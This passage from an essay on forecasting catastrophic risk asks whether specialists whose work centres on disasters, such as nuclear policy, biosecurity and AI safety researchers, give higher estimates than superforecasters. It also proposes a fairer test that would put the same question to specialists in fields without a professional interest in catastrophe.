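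Even if Slovic was right, his finding doesn't contradict the XPT. In both the XPT and the 2024 study, experts rated the risk of nuclear war lower than the public did but higher than superforecasters did. Whether specialists seem to play risks down or exaggerate them therefore depends on which group they are compared with.

The type of specialist also matters. An engineer who assesses power stations deals with frequent small faults and rare serious accidents, and may become more confident after learning how the safety systems work. A nuclear policy expert studies what happens when deterrence fails. Both are nuclear experts, but they focus on different things and may have chosen their work for different reasons.

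### Specialists in a subject and specialists in its disasters

A narrower version of the general-pessimism explanation would apply only to people whose work focuses on catastrophes. Biosecurity researchers, nuclear policy analysts and AI safety researchers spend much of their time on how things could go disastrously wrong, while the end of civilisation is at most a small part of the job for climate scientists and virologists.

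This version fits the evidence from climate and covid better than a claim about all specialists. It also fits the 2025 biorisk study, in which many of the experts were working biologists and their forecasts were similar to the superforecasters'. The mainstream nuclear specialists of 2024 gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters, but a large part of their profession's purpose is to prevent nuclear war. Their estimates are evidence that high forecasts don't come only from people recruited from existential-risk circles, but they don't show that specialists in every field give high forecasts.

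If the narrower version is right, the gap over AI should depend on which experts the organisers ask. People who build AI systems or study their economic effects should be closer to the superforecasters than safety researchers are. Field's survey of AI experts and the lower estimates from the broader panel in 2026 both suggest this, although the panel gave its estimates four years after the XPT.

However, most of the evidence that specialists are calm concerns milder or more familiar outcomes. The climate scientists forecast temperatures, the covid experts forecast the course of a pandemic that had already begun, and the biologists forecast the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Ordinary climate scientists might also be several times more pessimistic than superforecasters if asked about the death of a tenth of humanity. A fair test would involve asking the XPT's catastrophe question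 of superforecasters and, at the same time, of specialists who have no professional interest in catastrophe, such as oceanographers or crop scientists. The question would also need to cover deaths over several decades, since a five-year limit would exclude much of the harm that climate specialists worry about.
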